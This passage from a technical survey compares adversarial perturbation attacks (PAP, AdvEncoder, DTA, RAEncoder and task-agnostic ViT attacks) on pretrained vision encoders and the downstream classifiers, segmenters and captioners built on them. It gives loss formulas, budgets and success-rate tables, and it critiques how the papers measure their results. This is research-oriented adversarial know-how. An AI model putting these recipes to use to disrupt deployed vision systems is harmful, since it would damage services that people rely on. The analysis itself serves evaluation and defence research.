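This ambiguity makes it hard to convert their figures to error rates. For example, AdvEncoder's universal perturbation has a success rate of 55.87% on the STL10 classifier above. If that is the share of correct predictions that became wrong, the error rate under attack is about 72%. If it is the share of all predictions that changed, the error rate could be anywhere from 56% to 93%. Both calculations assume that no wrong prediction becomes correct. Comparing 55.87% directly with one of DTA's error rates therefore understates AdvEncoder's effect, possibly by a lot.

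### Ceilings

An attack that makes a classifier give every image the same label leaves it useless, but the error rate stays below 100% because the label is correct for images that belong to that class. With K equally common classes, the error rate is 1 − 1/K, which is 90% for 10 classes, 97.30% for 37, 99% for 100 and 99.01% for 101.

These values appear repeatedly in the results of Zheng and colleagues. Against models adapted from the MAE encoder with LoRA, PAP produces an error rate of exactly 90.00% on STL10. On Food, which has 101 classes, PAP and DTA both produce 99.01%, with LoRA and with AdaptFormer. Random guessing would give similar error rates, but they would vary by a few tenths of a point on test sets of this size. The repeated exact matches suggest that the models gave nearly every image the same label.

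An error rate of 99.01% on Food does not indicate a stronger attack than 90.00% on STL10, because each is the rate a classifier would have if it gave every image the same label. Differences between attacks are also hard to see near this level. Ban and Dong report an average error rate of 95.30% for PAP on fine-tuned MAE models, and Zheng and colleagues report 94.74% on the same ten datasets with a smaller perturbation budget. Giving every image the same label would produce an average of about 96% on these datasets. Both results are so close to that average that comparing them reveals little about the effect of the budget.

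A per-image attack can exceed the ceiling by pushing each picture away from its own class, which leaves the model wrong more often than if it guessed. DTA, for example, reaches 93.69% on CIFAR10 against one LoRA model. The ceiling also shifts when classes are unequal in size. Lei and colleagues tested on ANIMALS10, an unbalanced set of animal photographs, and robust accuracy was 6.48% when every image received the target label, an error rate of 93.52%.

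The targeted fooling rate can reach 100%, but it is above zero even without an attack. Lei and colleagues divide by all attacked images, including those that already had the target label, so an accurate classifier with ten equally sized classes would have a rate of about 10% with no attack. They also define the target as the label that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen picture. If the classifier mislabels a picture of a horse as a dog, an attack that makes it label every image "dog" has a rate of 100%, even though the attacker presumably wanted "horse".

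### Settings that change the rate

Two rates with the same definition can still come from very different tests. Zhou and colleagues resize every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which leaves 12,288 colour values, about a twelfth of the number in a 224 by 224 image. A larger image gives an attacker more values to adjust but also gives the classifier more evidence. The main experiments in these papers don't vary image size, so they don't show which effect is larger.

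Small images probably also contribute to low clean accuracy. On STL10, classifiers built on Zhou and colleagues' ImageNet-pretrained encoders have clean accuracies of 61% to 66%, while Zheng and colleagues' larger, fine-tuned models reach 97% to 99%. A less accurate classifier tends to have smaller margins, so its answers are easier to change.

CIFAR10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the experimenters enlarge them before adding the perturbation, so the perturbation can contain finer detail than the original file can hold. An attacker who can only upload a 32 by 32 file could not deliver that detail.

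Success rates also depend on network size. Zheng and colleagues ran DTA against small, base and large vision transformers, all pretrained with labels using the AugReg recipe and fully fine-tuned on four datasets. The average error rate was 93% for the small network, 88% for the base and 75% for the large. AdvEncoder's main tests use ResNet-18, which is much smaller than all three.

The figures for the base-size transformer are less reliable than the others. The paper gives DTA's error rate on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, as 89.88% in the main results and 71.15% in the size comparison, though it describes the models as the same kind. The PAP figures in the size comparison are identical to those given elsewhere for DINO models, so they are probably a copying error.

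The number of classes affects the attack success rate as well as its ceiling, because a poorly aimed shift succeeds more easily when there are many classes. AdvEncoder's four downstream datasets have 10, 10, 43 and 100 classes, while the ten datasets in the PAP and DTA papers have between 10 and 200.

Lei and colleagues say they clip the perturbation to a limit ε but don't give its value. A separate term in their training loss keeps the perturbation faint. When they removed that term, the attacked images were visibly different from the originals, which suggests that any limit still in force was loose. Their targeted fooling rates are therefore difficult to compare with results at 10/255.

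#### Choosing the best result after seeing the answers

Ban and Dong saved each perturbation after 1,000, 5,000, 30,000 and 60,000 steps, tested all four versions, and reported the best result. An attacker who has never seen the victim's model can't tell which version is best. If the four had error rates of 50%, 60%, 80% and 70%, the paper would report 80%, while an attacker who picked one at random would get 65% on average. If the best version differs between datasets, the reported average may not match the average of any single perturbation.

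Zheng and colleagues also tuned the settings of every attack and reported the best results. One of DTA's settings is a threshold that decides whether attacking the encoder's first layer is enough. They say its best value may vary in practice, and that an attacker could tune it with more knowledge of the downstream task, which a downstream-agnostic attacker lacks.

Tuning of this kind inflates all the success rates in a comparison, but it may not change which attack ranks first, since the older methods also benefited from it. The rates are best read as what an attacker could achieve with a lucky choice of settings.

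Lei and colleagues fixed their main setting at one value and used a single target picture in the main tests. They then tried nine other pictures against one encoder. The average targeted fooling rate ranged from 84% to 100% depending on the picture.

### The main papers side by side

The table describes each paper's main classification tests.

| | PAP (Ban and Dong) | AdvEncoder (Zhou and colleagues) | DTA (Zheng and colleagues) | Targeted attack (Lei and colleagues) |
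|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline measure | Error rate on the whole test set | Not defined; probably the share of predictions changed | Error rate on the whole test set | Targeted fooling rate |
| Score with no attack | Clean error rate | 0% if the reading above is right | Clean error rate | Share of clean images that already have the target label |
| Perturbation | Universal | Universal | Per-image | Per-image, from a generator |
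| Victim's encoder | Fine-tuned | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned, LoRA or AdaptFormer | Frozen |
| Network | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-base | ResNet-18 | ViT-base | ResNet-18 |
| Image size | 224 by 224 | 64 by 64 | 224 by 224 | Not stated |
| Classes per dataset | 10 to 200 | 10 to 100 | 10 to 200 | 10 |
| Budget | 0.05, or 12.75/255 | 10/255 | 10/255 | Not stated |
| Choice of result | Best of four saved versions | One fixed setting | Best after tuning | One fixed setting and one target picture |

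## Universal perturbations tested on self-supervised encoders with a new classifier head

Zhou and colleagues tested AdvEncoder's universal patterns on classifiers with a frozen encoder and a new head. The tests covered nearly 900 combinations of encoder, attacker's dataset, downstream dataset and pattern type.

### How AdvEncoder computes its pattern

Zhou and colleagues train a generator, a network that turns 100 random numbers into a pattern the size of an image, whereas PGD would adjust the pattern's pixel values directly. They draw the random numbers once and keep them fixed, so the pattern changes only when the generator's weights change.

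1. The generator turns the fixed numbers into a pattern.
2. The program cuts every value of the pattern back to the budget, 10/255.
3. It adds the pattern to 256 images from the attacker's dataset.
4. It runs the clean and the attacked images through the public encoder, whose weights stay fixed.
5. It computes a loss from the images and their embeddings, works backwards to the generator's weights and adjusts them to lower the loss.

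After 20 passes through the attacker's dataset, the attacker saves the pattern and no longer needs the generator. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

L = 1 · L_adv + 5 · L_hfc + 1 · L_q

L_adv = log [ exp(sim(g(xᵢ + δ), g(xᵢ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(g(xᵢ + δ), g(xⱼ))/τ) ]

L_hfc = −‖H(x + δ) − H(x)‖

L_q = ‖(x + δ) − x‖

Here g is the encoder, δ is the pattern and τ is a constant. H is a filter that keeps only an image's high-frequency content, meaning rapid changes between neighbouring pixels such as edges and fine texture. The sum in L_adv runs over the other images.

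L_adv is an InfoNCE loss, the type of contrastive loss that SimCLR uses, but without the minus sign. Lowering it makes an attacked image's embedding less similar to that of its clean version and more similar to those of other clean images. With only one other image, L_adv is the similarity to the clean version minus the similarity to the other image, divided by τ. If τ is 0.5, the similarity to the clean version falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and the similarity to the other image rises from 0.1 to 0.7, then L_adv falls from 1.6 to −0.8.

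Pulling the attacked image towards other images has an advantage over maximizing distance, because a classifier head is more likely to use the directions in which real images differ. But the attacker has no labels, so some of the other images may belong to the same class as the attacked one.

### The argument for targeting texture

Zhou and colleagues add the high-frequency term because they expect that pushing embeddings apart without it would require a large perturbation budget. They cite research suggesting that neural networks rely heavily on texture and that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency. They argue that a change in texture can guide the attack as labels do in an ordinary one.

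The formula does not fully match this argument. Filters that separate frequencies are usually linear, and for a linear filter H(x + δ) − H(x) equals H(δ). The term then does not depend on the image and only measures how much fine detail the pattern contains. The encoder appears only in L_adv, so this term cannot be used to identify the textures the encoder relies on.

The size penalty L_q is the length of the pattern. With a weight of 5 on the high-frequency term and 1 on the penalty, enlarging a pattern lowers the sum of the two whenever more than 4% of the pattern's squared length is high-frequency. If the filter is linear, these terms therefore push the generator towards a fine-grained pattern as large as the limit of 10/255 allows, and this limit is the main thing keeping the pattern faint.

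In Zhou and colleagues' plots of SimCLR embeddings, an older universal perturbation moved images out of their classes, but the downstream model still classified many of them correctly. AdvEncoder moved the attacked images into one cluster, away from the clean images. A linear head tends to give nearby embeddings the same label, so it would give nearly all the attacked images the same label.

### Results with a linear head

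The encoders are ResNet-18 networks from solo-learn, a public library of self-supervised models. Each was pretrained on CIFAR10 or ImageNet with one of fourteen methods, all self-supervised except SupCon, a contrastive method that uses labels. The downstream datasets are CIFAR10, STL10, GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign) and 100 classes of ImageNet.

The table gives success rates when the attacker's dataset is CIFAR10. Each cell shows the average over the fourteen encoders, then the lowest and highest rates. The patch replaces about 11 by 11 pixels in the bottom right corner of each 64 by 64 image, which is 3% of the image.

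| Downstream dataset | Perturbation, CIFAR10 encoders | Perturbation, ImageNet encoders | Patch, CIFAR10 encoders | Patch, ImageNet encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 84% (57–94) | 80% (70–90) | 81% (61–91) | 90% (88–92) |
| STL10 | 53% (30–72) | 57% (45–68) | 80% (66–90) | 89% (82–92) |
| GTSRB | 85% (69–93) | 72% (64–82) | 92% (89–98) | 96% (91–99) |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 80% (67–92) | 74% (66–84) | 97% (95–100) | 99% (98–99) |

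Zhou and colleagues also average each encoder's rates over the four downstream datasets and two attacker's datasets, CIFAR10 and ImageNet. The universal perturbation averages 61% to 88% on encoders pretrained on CIFAR10 and 67% to 83% on those pretrained on ImageNet. On STL10, however, it scores only 30% against the SimCLR encoder pretrained on CIFAR10 and 32% against MoCo v2+, another contrastive encoder.

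The table's best example of a downstream-agnostic attack is the one on ImageNet encoders tested on STL10, because the pretraining data, the victim's data and the attacker's dataset all differ, whereas all three are the same for CIFAR10 encoders tested on CIFAR10 images.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MoCo and SimCLR encoders are more robust than the others and BYOL, NNCLR and SupCon encoders are relatively weak. Their tables only partly support this. Of the fourteen methods, SupCon has the highest average attack success rate when pretrained on CIFAR10 (88%) but the lowest when pretrained on ImageNet (67%). SimCLR's average for ImageNet encoders, 73%, is close to the average for all methods. The training method alone therefore doesn't predict how vulnerable an encoder is.

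The patch averages 78% to 94% per method on CIFAR10 encoders and 91% to 95% on ImageNet encoders. Many of its scores are close to the highest possible when every image gets the same label. For a SwAV encoder pretrained on CIFAR10, patches made with four different attacker datasets all scored 97.09% on the traffic signs, which also suggests that every image got the same label. SimCLR's apparent robustness doesn't hold against patches, which average 94% on the CIFAR10-pretrained version.

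#### Which images the attacker uses

According to Zhou and colleagues, AdvEncoder works better when the attacker's dataset resembles the encoder's pretraining data and the victim's data. Their STL10 tables cover four attacker datasets, so the claim can be checked. The rates below are for the universal perturbation, averaged over the fourteen encoders.

| Attacker's dataset | CIFAR10 encoders | ImageNet encoders |
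|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67% | 64% |
| CIFAR10 | 53% | 57% |
| STL10, the victim's own dataset | 57% | 54% |
| GTSRB | 45% | 50% |

The attack worked best with ImageNet images for both groups of encoders, including those pretrained on CIFAR10. Images from the victim's own dataset were not much better than CIFAR10 images for one group and slightly worse for the other, so similarity to the victim's data can't be the whole explanation. STL10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, so the quantity and variety of the attacker's images may matter as much as their subject. Even perturbations crafted on traffic signs changed about half of the labels on STL10.

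A later paper from the same research group, *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, reports that the attacker's choice of dataset has minimal effect on success rates. But for universal perturbations on STL10, the earlier tables show differences of 14 to 22 points between the best and worst choices.

### What each part contributes

Zhou and colleagues tested versions of AdvEncoder with parts removed, using STL10 and encoders pretrained on ImageNet. One version had no high-frequency term, and another had no generator and optimized the pattern directly with the same loss. They conclude from charts of the results that each part is important. No version omitted the InfoNCE term, so the tests don't show how much a fine-grained pattern could achieve without information from the encoder.

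They also varied the attacker's number of images from 100 to 50,000, using SimCLR and MoCo v2+ encoders pretrained on ImageNet. The universal perturbation generally improved with more images, with success rates between 50% and 85%. The patch's success rates stayed between 86% and 94%, so a patch needs very few images. In this experiment, both the attacker's and the victim's images came from CIFAR10, which probably helped the attacker.

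Patch size mattered less than one might expect. Zhou and colleagues tried patches covering 0.5% (about 20 pixels) to 5% of the image, and all of them scored above 80% on CIFAR10. For the universal perturbation, they tried budgets from 8/255 to 32/255 and found that some encoders are more sensitive to the budget than others. At 32/255, more than three times the standard limit, the pattern would be much easier to see.

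### Comparison with older universal attacks

Most older universal attacks need a classifier's outputs, so Zhou and colleagues gave the older attacks a complete classifier, made of the encoder and a head trained on the encoder's pretraining data, while AdvEncoder had only the encoder. All the attacks used CIFAR10 images and six encoders pretrained on ImageNet, and the victim's task was classifying STL10 images.

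| Attack | Average success rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvEncoder, universal perturbation | 56% | 53–62% |
| FFF | 49% | 46–52% |
| SSP | 49% | 46–51% |
| UAP, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 46% | 42–49% |
| PAP, best of three versions | 42% | 30–47% |
| UPGD | 20% | 18–24% |
| NAG | 15% | 7–26% |
| AdvEncoder, patch | 88% | 82–91% |
| UA-PAT, an older patch | 53% | 35–79% |

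AdvEncoder's perturbation had the highest rate on every encoder. It led the best older method by 15 points on DINO, but by just over 2 points on SimCLR and MoCo v2+. The comparison uses a single downstream dataset, so small leads could depend on the choice of dataset. AdvEncoder's patch led UA-PAT by much more, 35 points on average.

PAP was at a disadvantage in this test because it is designed for an attacker who has the encoder's pretraining images, and here it had only CIFAR10. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* compared five universal attacks and found that PAP performed best overall when the attacker had full knowledge of the pretraining, while AdvEncoder performed best when the attacker had partial knowledge.

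### Image retrieval

An image retrieval system has no classifier head. It embeds a query picture and returns the stored pictures with the closest embeddings, so an attack that moves an embedding disrupts it directly. Zhou and colleagues measured mean average precision over the ten closest results, which is high when the top results show the same kind of object as the query.

On STL10, the universal perturbation lowered the score from 63–81%, depending on the encoder, to 22–25%. On traffic signs, it lowered the score from 84–94% to 31–46%. The patch was slightly more effective than the perturbation against some encoders on STL10 and slightly less effective against others, but on traffic signs it lowered the score to 10–14%.

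Under the perturbation, the single closest picture had the right class for 10% to 12% of the STL10 queries, compared with 66% to nearly 100% without it. A random choice among ten classes would do roughly as well as the perturbed encoders. All these percentages are multiples of one third of a percentage point, which suggests that Zhou and colleagues used about 300 queries per test, so differences of a few points between encoders mean little.

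The paper describes the encoders in the retrieval test as pretrained on CIFAR10, but the main results match the appendix figures for encoders pretrained on ImageNet. The appendix reports large drops for both groups of encoders.

### A rerun by another group

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, a defence paper by a different research group, reruns AdvEncoder against undefended classifiers. The rerun covers eleven of the fourteen training methods, again with ResNet-18, a budget of 10/255 and CIFAR10 as the attacker's dataset. The classifier head has three fully connected layers instead of one. The three additional downstream datasets are SVHN, ANIMALS10 and a 20-class version of ImageNet.

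The paper reports accuracy before and after the attack, which avoids the uncertainty about how Zhou and colleagues count success. The table gives averages over the eleven encoders, with the relative loss of accuracy in brackets.

| Downstream dataset | CIFAR10 encoders, clean and attacked | ImageNet encoders, clean and attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 93.3%, 22.4% (76% lost) | 69.7%, 14.9% (79% lost) |
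| GTSRB | 79.2%, 17.2% (78% lost) | 70.1%, 14.2% (80% lost) |
| SVHN | 66.4%, 13.1% (80% lost) | 65.2%, 12.8% (80% lost) |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 63.1%, 33.2% (47% lost) | 50.5%, 23.5% (53% lost) |
| ANIMALS10 | 88.5%, 54.2% (39% lost) | 66.0%, 43.0% (35% lost) |
| STL10 | 82.6%, 52.0% (37% lost) | 63.7%, 36.0% (44% lost) |

The rerun confirms that the attack works, even against a head with several layers. It also confirms that STL10 classifiers are harder to fool and that encoders differ widely in resistance. With CIFAR10 encoders, accuracy on attacked STL10 images ranged from 32% for DINO to 68% for SimCLR. SimCLR and MoCo v2+ were the most resistant encoders in this setting, as in Zhou and colleagues' test. The least resistant was DINO in the rerun but SupCon in the original.

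Classifiers lost at least three quarters of their accuracy on CIFAR10, GTSRB and SVHN, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and roughly a third to a half on the three datasets of larger photographs. Tiny images have little fine detail after enlargement, so a fine-grained pattern may stand out more to the encoder. The pattern may also work better on tiny images because the attacker computed it on CIFAR10.

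Subject matter could be a third explanation, since digits and traffic signs look unlike the encoders' pretraining images. It can't explain why the CIFAR10 encoders lost 76% of their accuracy on CIFAR10 itself. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of image size and the attacker's dataset, but either would make the results on tiny images a poor guide to attacks on ordinary photographs.

### A universal perturbation for protecting datasets

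*RAEncoder* (Xing, Tian and colleagues, 2025) adapts AdvEncoder to protect datasets. The owner of a dataset adds a universal pattern to its images before sharing them, so that unauthorized users get misleading embeddings from public encoders. Authorized users receive the secret numbers that the generator turns into the pattern, so they can recreate it and subtract it exactly. The generator also learns to output an almost blank pattern for any other input, so outsiders can't recover the images by trying random numbers.

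RAEncoder's loss for the pattern has the same three kinds of term as AdvEncoder's, with a weight of 5 on the InfoNCE term and 1 on the other two. Xing and colleagues attribute the value of 5 to AdvEncoder, but AdvEncoder gives that weight to the high-frequency term. They also justify the high-frequency term differently from AdvEncoder, arguing that people notice fine-grained changes less easily. Removing the term lowered a standard score of visual similarity to the original images from 0.85 to 0.80. This result fits the formula, which favours fine-grained patterns whether or not the encoder relies on texture.

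With RAEncoder, a dataset owner computes the pattern on the images to be protected, so its results can be compared with AdvEncoder's only where the attacker's dataset and the downstream dataset are the same. The table shows average success rates at the same budget for the six encoders that both papers tested.

| Dataset | AdvEncoder, CIFAR10 encoders | RAEncoder, CIFAR10 encoders | AdvEncoder, ImageNet encoders | RAEncoder, ImageNet encoders |
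|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 83% | 79% | 79% | 87% |
| STL10 | 63% | 46% | 52% | 65% |
| GTSRB | 89% | 81% | 75% | 82% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 83% | 78% | 99% |

RAEncoder has lower success rates than AdvEncoder on all four datasets for the CIFAR10 encoders and higher rates on all four for the ImageNet encoders. These rates come from separate experiments, as Xing and colleagues did not run AdvEncoder, so they don't establish that either loss weighting is better. Xing and colleagues describe their success rates as above 80% in almost all settings, but only 31 of the 48 are, and none of those are for STL10.

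### From small encoders to large backbones

These experiments cover many ways of training an encoder, and the attack had some effect on every one. But all the main tests use ResNet-18, and the classifiers built on it can be weak. On the 100 ImageNet classes, Zhou and colleagues' ImageNet encoders reach only 38% to 57% clean accuracy. Developers normally choose a large public encoder to get much better accuracy than that, which would probably also make the classifier harder to fool.

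The argument about texture is also based on studies of convolutional networks such as ResNet. Vision transformers, which include DINOv2 and many CLIP models, process images differently, and the ResNet-18 tests don't show whether the high-frequency term helps fool them.

Zhou and colleagues ran a few tests on larger networks. They report successful attacks on traffic-sign classifiers built on five CLIP encoders (two ResNets and three vision transformers). But traffic signs are among the datasets on which ResNet-18 classifiers were easiest to fool, so these tests don't show how well the attack would work on ordinary photographs. Using ImageNet as the attacker's dataset, they also report success against object detection and segmentation models that they had fine-tuned from a MoCo v2 encoder with a ResNet-50 backbone.

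## Per-image attacks on large vision backbones across several tasks

Per-image attacks may succeed with fainter perturbations than universal attacks need. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) ran per-image attacks on 18 vision transformers and measured the loss of performance on several tasks at once. The transformers came from seven self-supervised methods, including DINO, DINOv2 and masked-image training (MAE), and had between 21 million and 1.1 billion weights. In the main tests, the encoder stayed frozen and each task had its own head.

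### How the attack works

Besides one token per patch, these transformers carry an extra one, the class token, whose job is to summarize the whole picture. Pulfer and colleagues aim at the class token, the patch tokens or both. Like DTA, their attack lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked features, but it first subtracts an average:

L = cos( g(x + δ) − μ, g(x) − μ )

Here g(x) stands for the chosen tokens and μ is their average over a set of training images. Subtracting μ matters when all an encoder's outputs lie far from zero in roughly the same direction. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the average is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

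The subtraction strengthened the attack only a little. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, it lowered accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2% for an MAE encoder and by half a percentage point or less for three others.

The attack runs 50 steps of PGD with a step size of 0.0004 and a limit of 8/255 per pixel value. If each step moves a value by at most the step size, 50 steps can move it by at most 0.02, or 5.1/255, so it never reaches the limit. The printed algorithm also lacks the random start that PGD needs when its loss is a cosine similarity. In the released code, rounding errors or some other small noise presumably cause the first change to the image.

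Pulfer and colleagues compare attacks at a fixed peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 40 decibels instead of a fixed ε. PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE is the average squared change in a pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. At 40 decibels, the typical change is about 2.5 steps, a quarter of the change made by a pattern that uses the full 10/255 budget at every pixel. They also round the attacked images to whole pixel values and save them as PNG files before testing, so the results hold for files that an attacker could upload.

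### Classification and segmentation

The most detailed comparison uses two DINOv2 encoders, ViT-S (small) and ViT-B (base), with heads trained on PascalVOC, a set of everyday photographs. The segmentation score is the intersection over union averaged over the classes (mIoU). For each class, this is the number of pixels given that label in both the prediction and the ground truth, divided by the number given it in either one. All values in the table are percentages.

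| Target of the perturbation | Attacker knows the task | ViT-S classification | ViT-S segmentation | ViT-B classification | ViT-B segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Class token | No | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Patch tokens | No | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Class and patch tokens | No | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Classifier's answer | Yes | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
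| Segmentation head's answer | Yes | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

Attacking the patch tokens, without knowing the task, was almost as damaging as attacking the task model directly. On ViT-S, the classifier scored 0.1 points higher under the patch-token attack than under the task-aware attack, and the segmentation model scored 2.4 points higher. On ViT-B, the patch-token attack damaged segmentation slightly more than the task-aware attack. These gaps are small enough to be noise, since Pulfer and colleagues report the task-aware segmentation score for the same ViT-S set-up as 9.2 in one place and 11.8 in another.

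When the perturbation was computed on the segmentation head, the classifier still labeled more than 40% of images correctly, so a task-aware attack can be the worse choice for an attacker who wants one image to disrupt several applications.

Pulfer and colleagues express the comparison as relative efficiency, which is the damage done by the task-agnostic attack divided by the damage done by the task-aware one. The lowest value in the table is 80%, for the class-token attack on ViT-B segmentation. Over all 18 encoders, the task-agnostic attacks came close to the task-aware ones, but they were clearly weaker on the MAE and I-JEPA families. (I-JEPA trains an encoder to predict the features of hidden parts of an image.)

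Relative efficiency can understate how much an attacker loses by not knowing the task. An attacker who knows the head could always use the task-agnostic perturbation, so the best task-aware perturbation is at least as harmful. If the task-agnostic one does more damage, PGD has failed to find the best task-aware one. This happened on Imagenette, where a DINOv2 ViT-B classifier kept 0.2% accuracy under the task-agnostic attack and 4.4% under the task-aware one. For an encoder trained with MSN, another self-supervised method, the task-aware attack did more damage, as expected, leaving 5.1% accuracy compared with 9.9% under the task-agnostic attack.

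### When a perturbation aimed at one token spares a head that reads another

The margin condition depends only on the vectors that the head receives. If a classifier reads only the class token, a perturbation that moves only the patch tokens doesn't change its output. Likewise, a perturbation that moves only the class token doesn't affect a segmentation head that reads only patch tokens.

Real perturbations are rarely this selective, because tokens exchange information in every layer of a transformer. A change in one patch early on spreads to the other patches and to the class token. But an attack that only lowers the similarity of one kind of token isn't optimized to move the other kind in a harmful direction.

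The PascalVOC results show a mild version of this effect, and only in one direction. The class-token attack left segmentation scores 8 to 16 points higher than the patch-token attack did, but the patch-token attack damaged the classifier more than the class-token attack did.

Measurements on the ViT-S encoder make this more puzzling. The class-token attack reduced the cosine similarity between the class token and its original direction to −0.8, but the classifier still got 7.5% of images right in this run. The patch-token attack reduced the similarity only to −0.3, yet accuracy fell to 0.1%.

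One possible explanation is that the classifier also uses the patch tokens. Elsewhere in the paper, Pulfer and colleagues build each image's feature vector by joining the class token to the average patch token, and a head trained on such vectors would be directly exposed to both attacks. Their segmentation heads for the 18-encoder comparison join the class token to every patch token. If the PascalVOC heads have the same design, the experiment can't show how well a head that uses only one kind of token would withstand the attacks.

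The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of token. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the class token after the sixth of the encoder's twelve layers, the classifier kept 91.1% accuracy. Attacks on the first layer reduced accuracy to 64.5%, and attacks on the fourth reduced it to 32.2%. Pulfer and colleagues do not explain why attacks on the middle layers were weak. For a frozen encoder, the last layer is the natural target because the heads take its output as their input.

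### Retrieval, captions and questions

Image retrieval, which uses no task-specific head, failed almost completely. On photographs of Oxford buildings, the attack lowered the mean average precision of a DINOv2 ViT-S from 82.1% to 0.6% on easy queries and from 41.4% to 0.5% on hard ones.

Captioning and question answering are a harder test because a large language model turns the encoder's output into the answer. Pulfer and colleagues attacked PaliGemma, a Google model that joins an image encoder called SigLIP to a language model called Gemma. They targeted only SigLIP's output, so they never had to run Gemma, which takes much more compute. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely captions match those written by people.

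| PSNR | Caption score | Yes/no questions | Number questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 131.4 | 95.9% | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| 45 dB | 33.0 | 83.4% | 50.6% | 53.4% |
| 40 dB | 16.4 | 76.0% | 38.7% | 41.6% |
| 35 dB | 3.6 | 67.5% | 25.6% | 28.5% |

The attacks harm question answering less than they harm classification, partly because a model can answer some questions without using the image. Guessing, for example, gets about half of the yes/no questions right.

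In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked the same model with a budget of 3/255, which also gives about 40 decibels. They compared PGD with the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), which averages the gradient over copies of the image whose blocks it has randomly resized, flipped or rotated. SIA was the stronger attack on PaliGemma, lowering accuracy on number questions from 72.7% to 32.4%, while PGD lowered it to 50.3%.

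In the same paper, PGD was the stronger attack on a DINOv2 segmentation model when the attacker knew the task, leaving an mIoU of 10.5% against 21.3% for SIA. SIA was stronger on PaliGemma, probably because the attacks there lowered only the similarity of embeddings, which PGD may do without much effect on the language model. SIA has to find changes that survive many distortions, which seem to affect the language model more.

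### Redirecting attention

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attack attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, with its own set of weights. The attack aims to stop each patch from taking in information from the patches it originally relied on.

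Their attention loss multiplies each clean weight by the attacked weight in the same position and adds up the products:

L_atn = Σ A_clean · A_attacked / (N − 1)²

N is the number of tokens. The sum covers all pairs of patch tokens, excluding the class token, and all the weight tables in the encoder's last layer. Suppose a patch gives three patches the weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The sum of products is 0.54 before the attack. If the attack changes the weights to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the sum falls to 0.18, and the patch draws most of its information from the patch that previously had the smallest weight.

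This loss usually has a nonzero gradient at the unmodified image, so the attack doesn't need a random start. Silva and colleagues add an embedding loss, the distance between the clean and attacked embeddings, and rescale it at every step to match the size of the attention loss. Their formula minimizes the sum of the two losses, which would pull the embeddings together, but their stated aim requires maximizing the distance. The attack takes 250 steps.

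The attention loss added little on tasks that depend on the whole image. On three vision transformers that classify ImageNet-style photographs, with a budget of 2/255, the embedding loss alone succeeded 96.5% to 98.1% of the time, the attention loss alone 83.5% to 86.4%, and the two together 97.4% to 98.4%. PGD with the correct labels reached 99.8% to 100%, which is 1.5 to 2.6 points higher than the combined loss achieved without labels.

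Attacking attention helped more with captioning. Silva and colleagues computed perturbations on a CLIP encoder with a budget of 8/255 and gave the perturbed images to BLIP-2, a captioning model. The CIDEr caption score fell from 1.29 to 0.19 with the embedding loss, 0.08 with the attention loss and 0.07 with both. (Their CIDEr scale is a hundred times smaller than Pulfer and colleagues'.) They conclude that attacks on attention suit tasks that depend on spatial detail, while attacks on embeddings suit classification and retrieval.

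### Segmentation and depth compared with an older embedding attack

Silva and colleagues also tested segmentation and depth estimation (predicting each pixel's distance). Both tests use frozen DINOv2 encoders and a budget of 8/255. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* had already run an embedding-only attack, EmbedAttack, on the same datasets. The two papers report identical scores for clean images and for the task-aware attacks, so their results can be compared in one table. Each cell gives the ViT-S result, then the ViT-B result. A successful attack lowers the segmentation score and raises the depth error.

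| Attack | Attacker knows the task | Segmentation score (mIoU) | Depth error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.42, 0.45 | 0.49, 0.46 |
| SegPGD for segmentation, DepthPGD for depth | Yes | 0.01, 0.01 | 2.60, 2.74 |
| Silva and colleagues, embedding loss | No | 0.026, 0.044 | 1.44, 1.07 |
| Silva and colleagues, attention loss | No | 0.008, 0.010 | 1.50, 1.35 |
| Silva and colleagues, both losses | No | 0.008, 0.009 | 1.46, 1.34 |
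| EmbedAttack | No | 0.01, 0.00 | 1.54, 1.29 |

Silva and colleagues' attention loss beats their own embedding loss on both tasks. It has no clear advantage over EmbedAttack, which they cite but leave out of their tables. EmbedAttack took only 20 steps and targeted different tokens for different tasks, the patch tokens for segmentation and depth and the class token for classification. If Silva and colleagues' embedding loss mainly covers the class token, much of the gain they credit to attention could come from targeting the patch tokens. A fair test would compare the attention loss with an embedding loss on the patch tokens, using the same number of steps.

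Choosing tokens for EmbedAttack also requires some knowledge of the task. The attacker doesn't need the head or its labels, but has to know whether the victim classifies whole images or labels individual pixels.

#### Why depth shows the cost of not knowing the task

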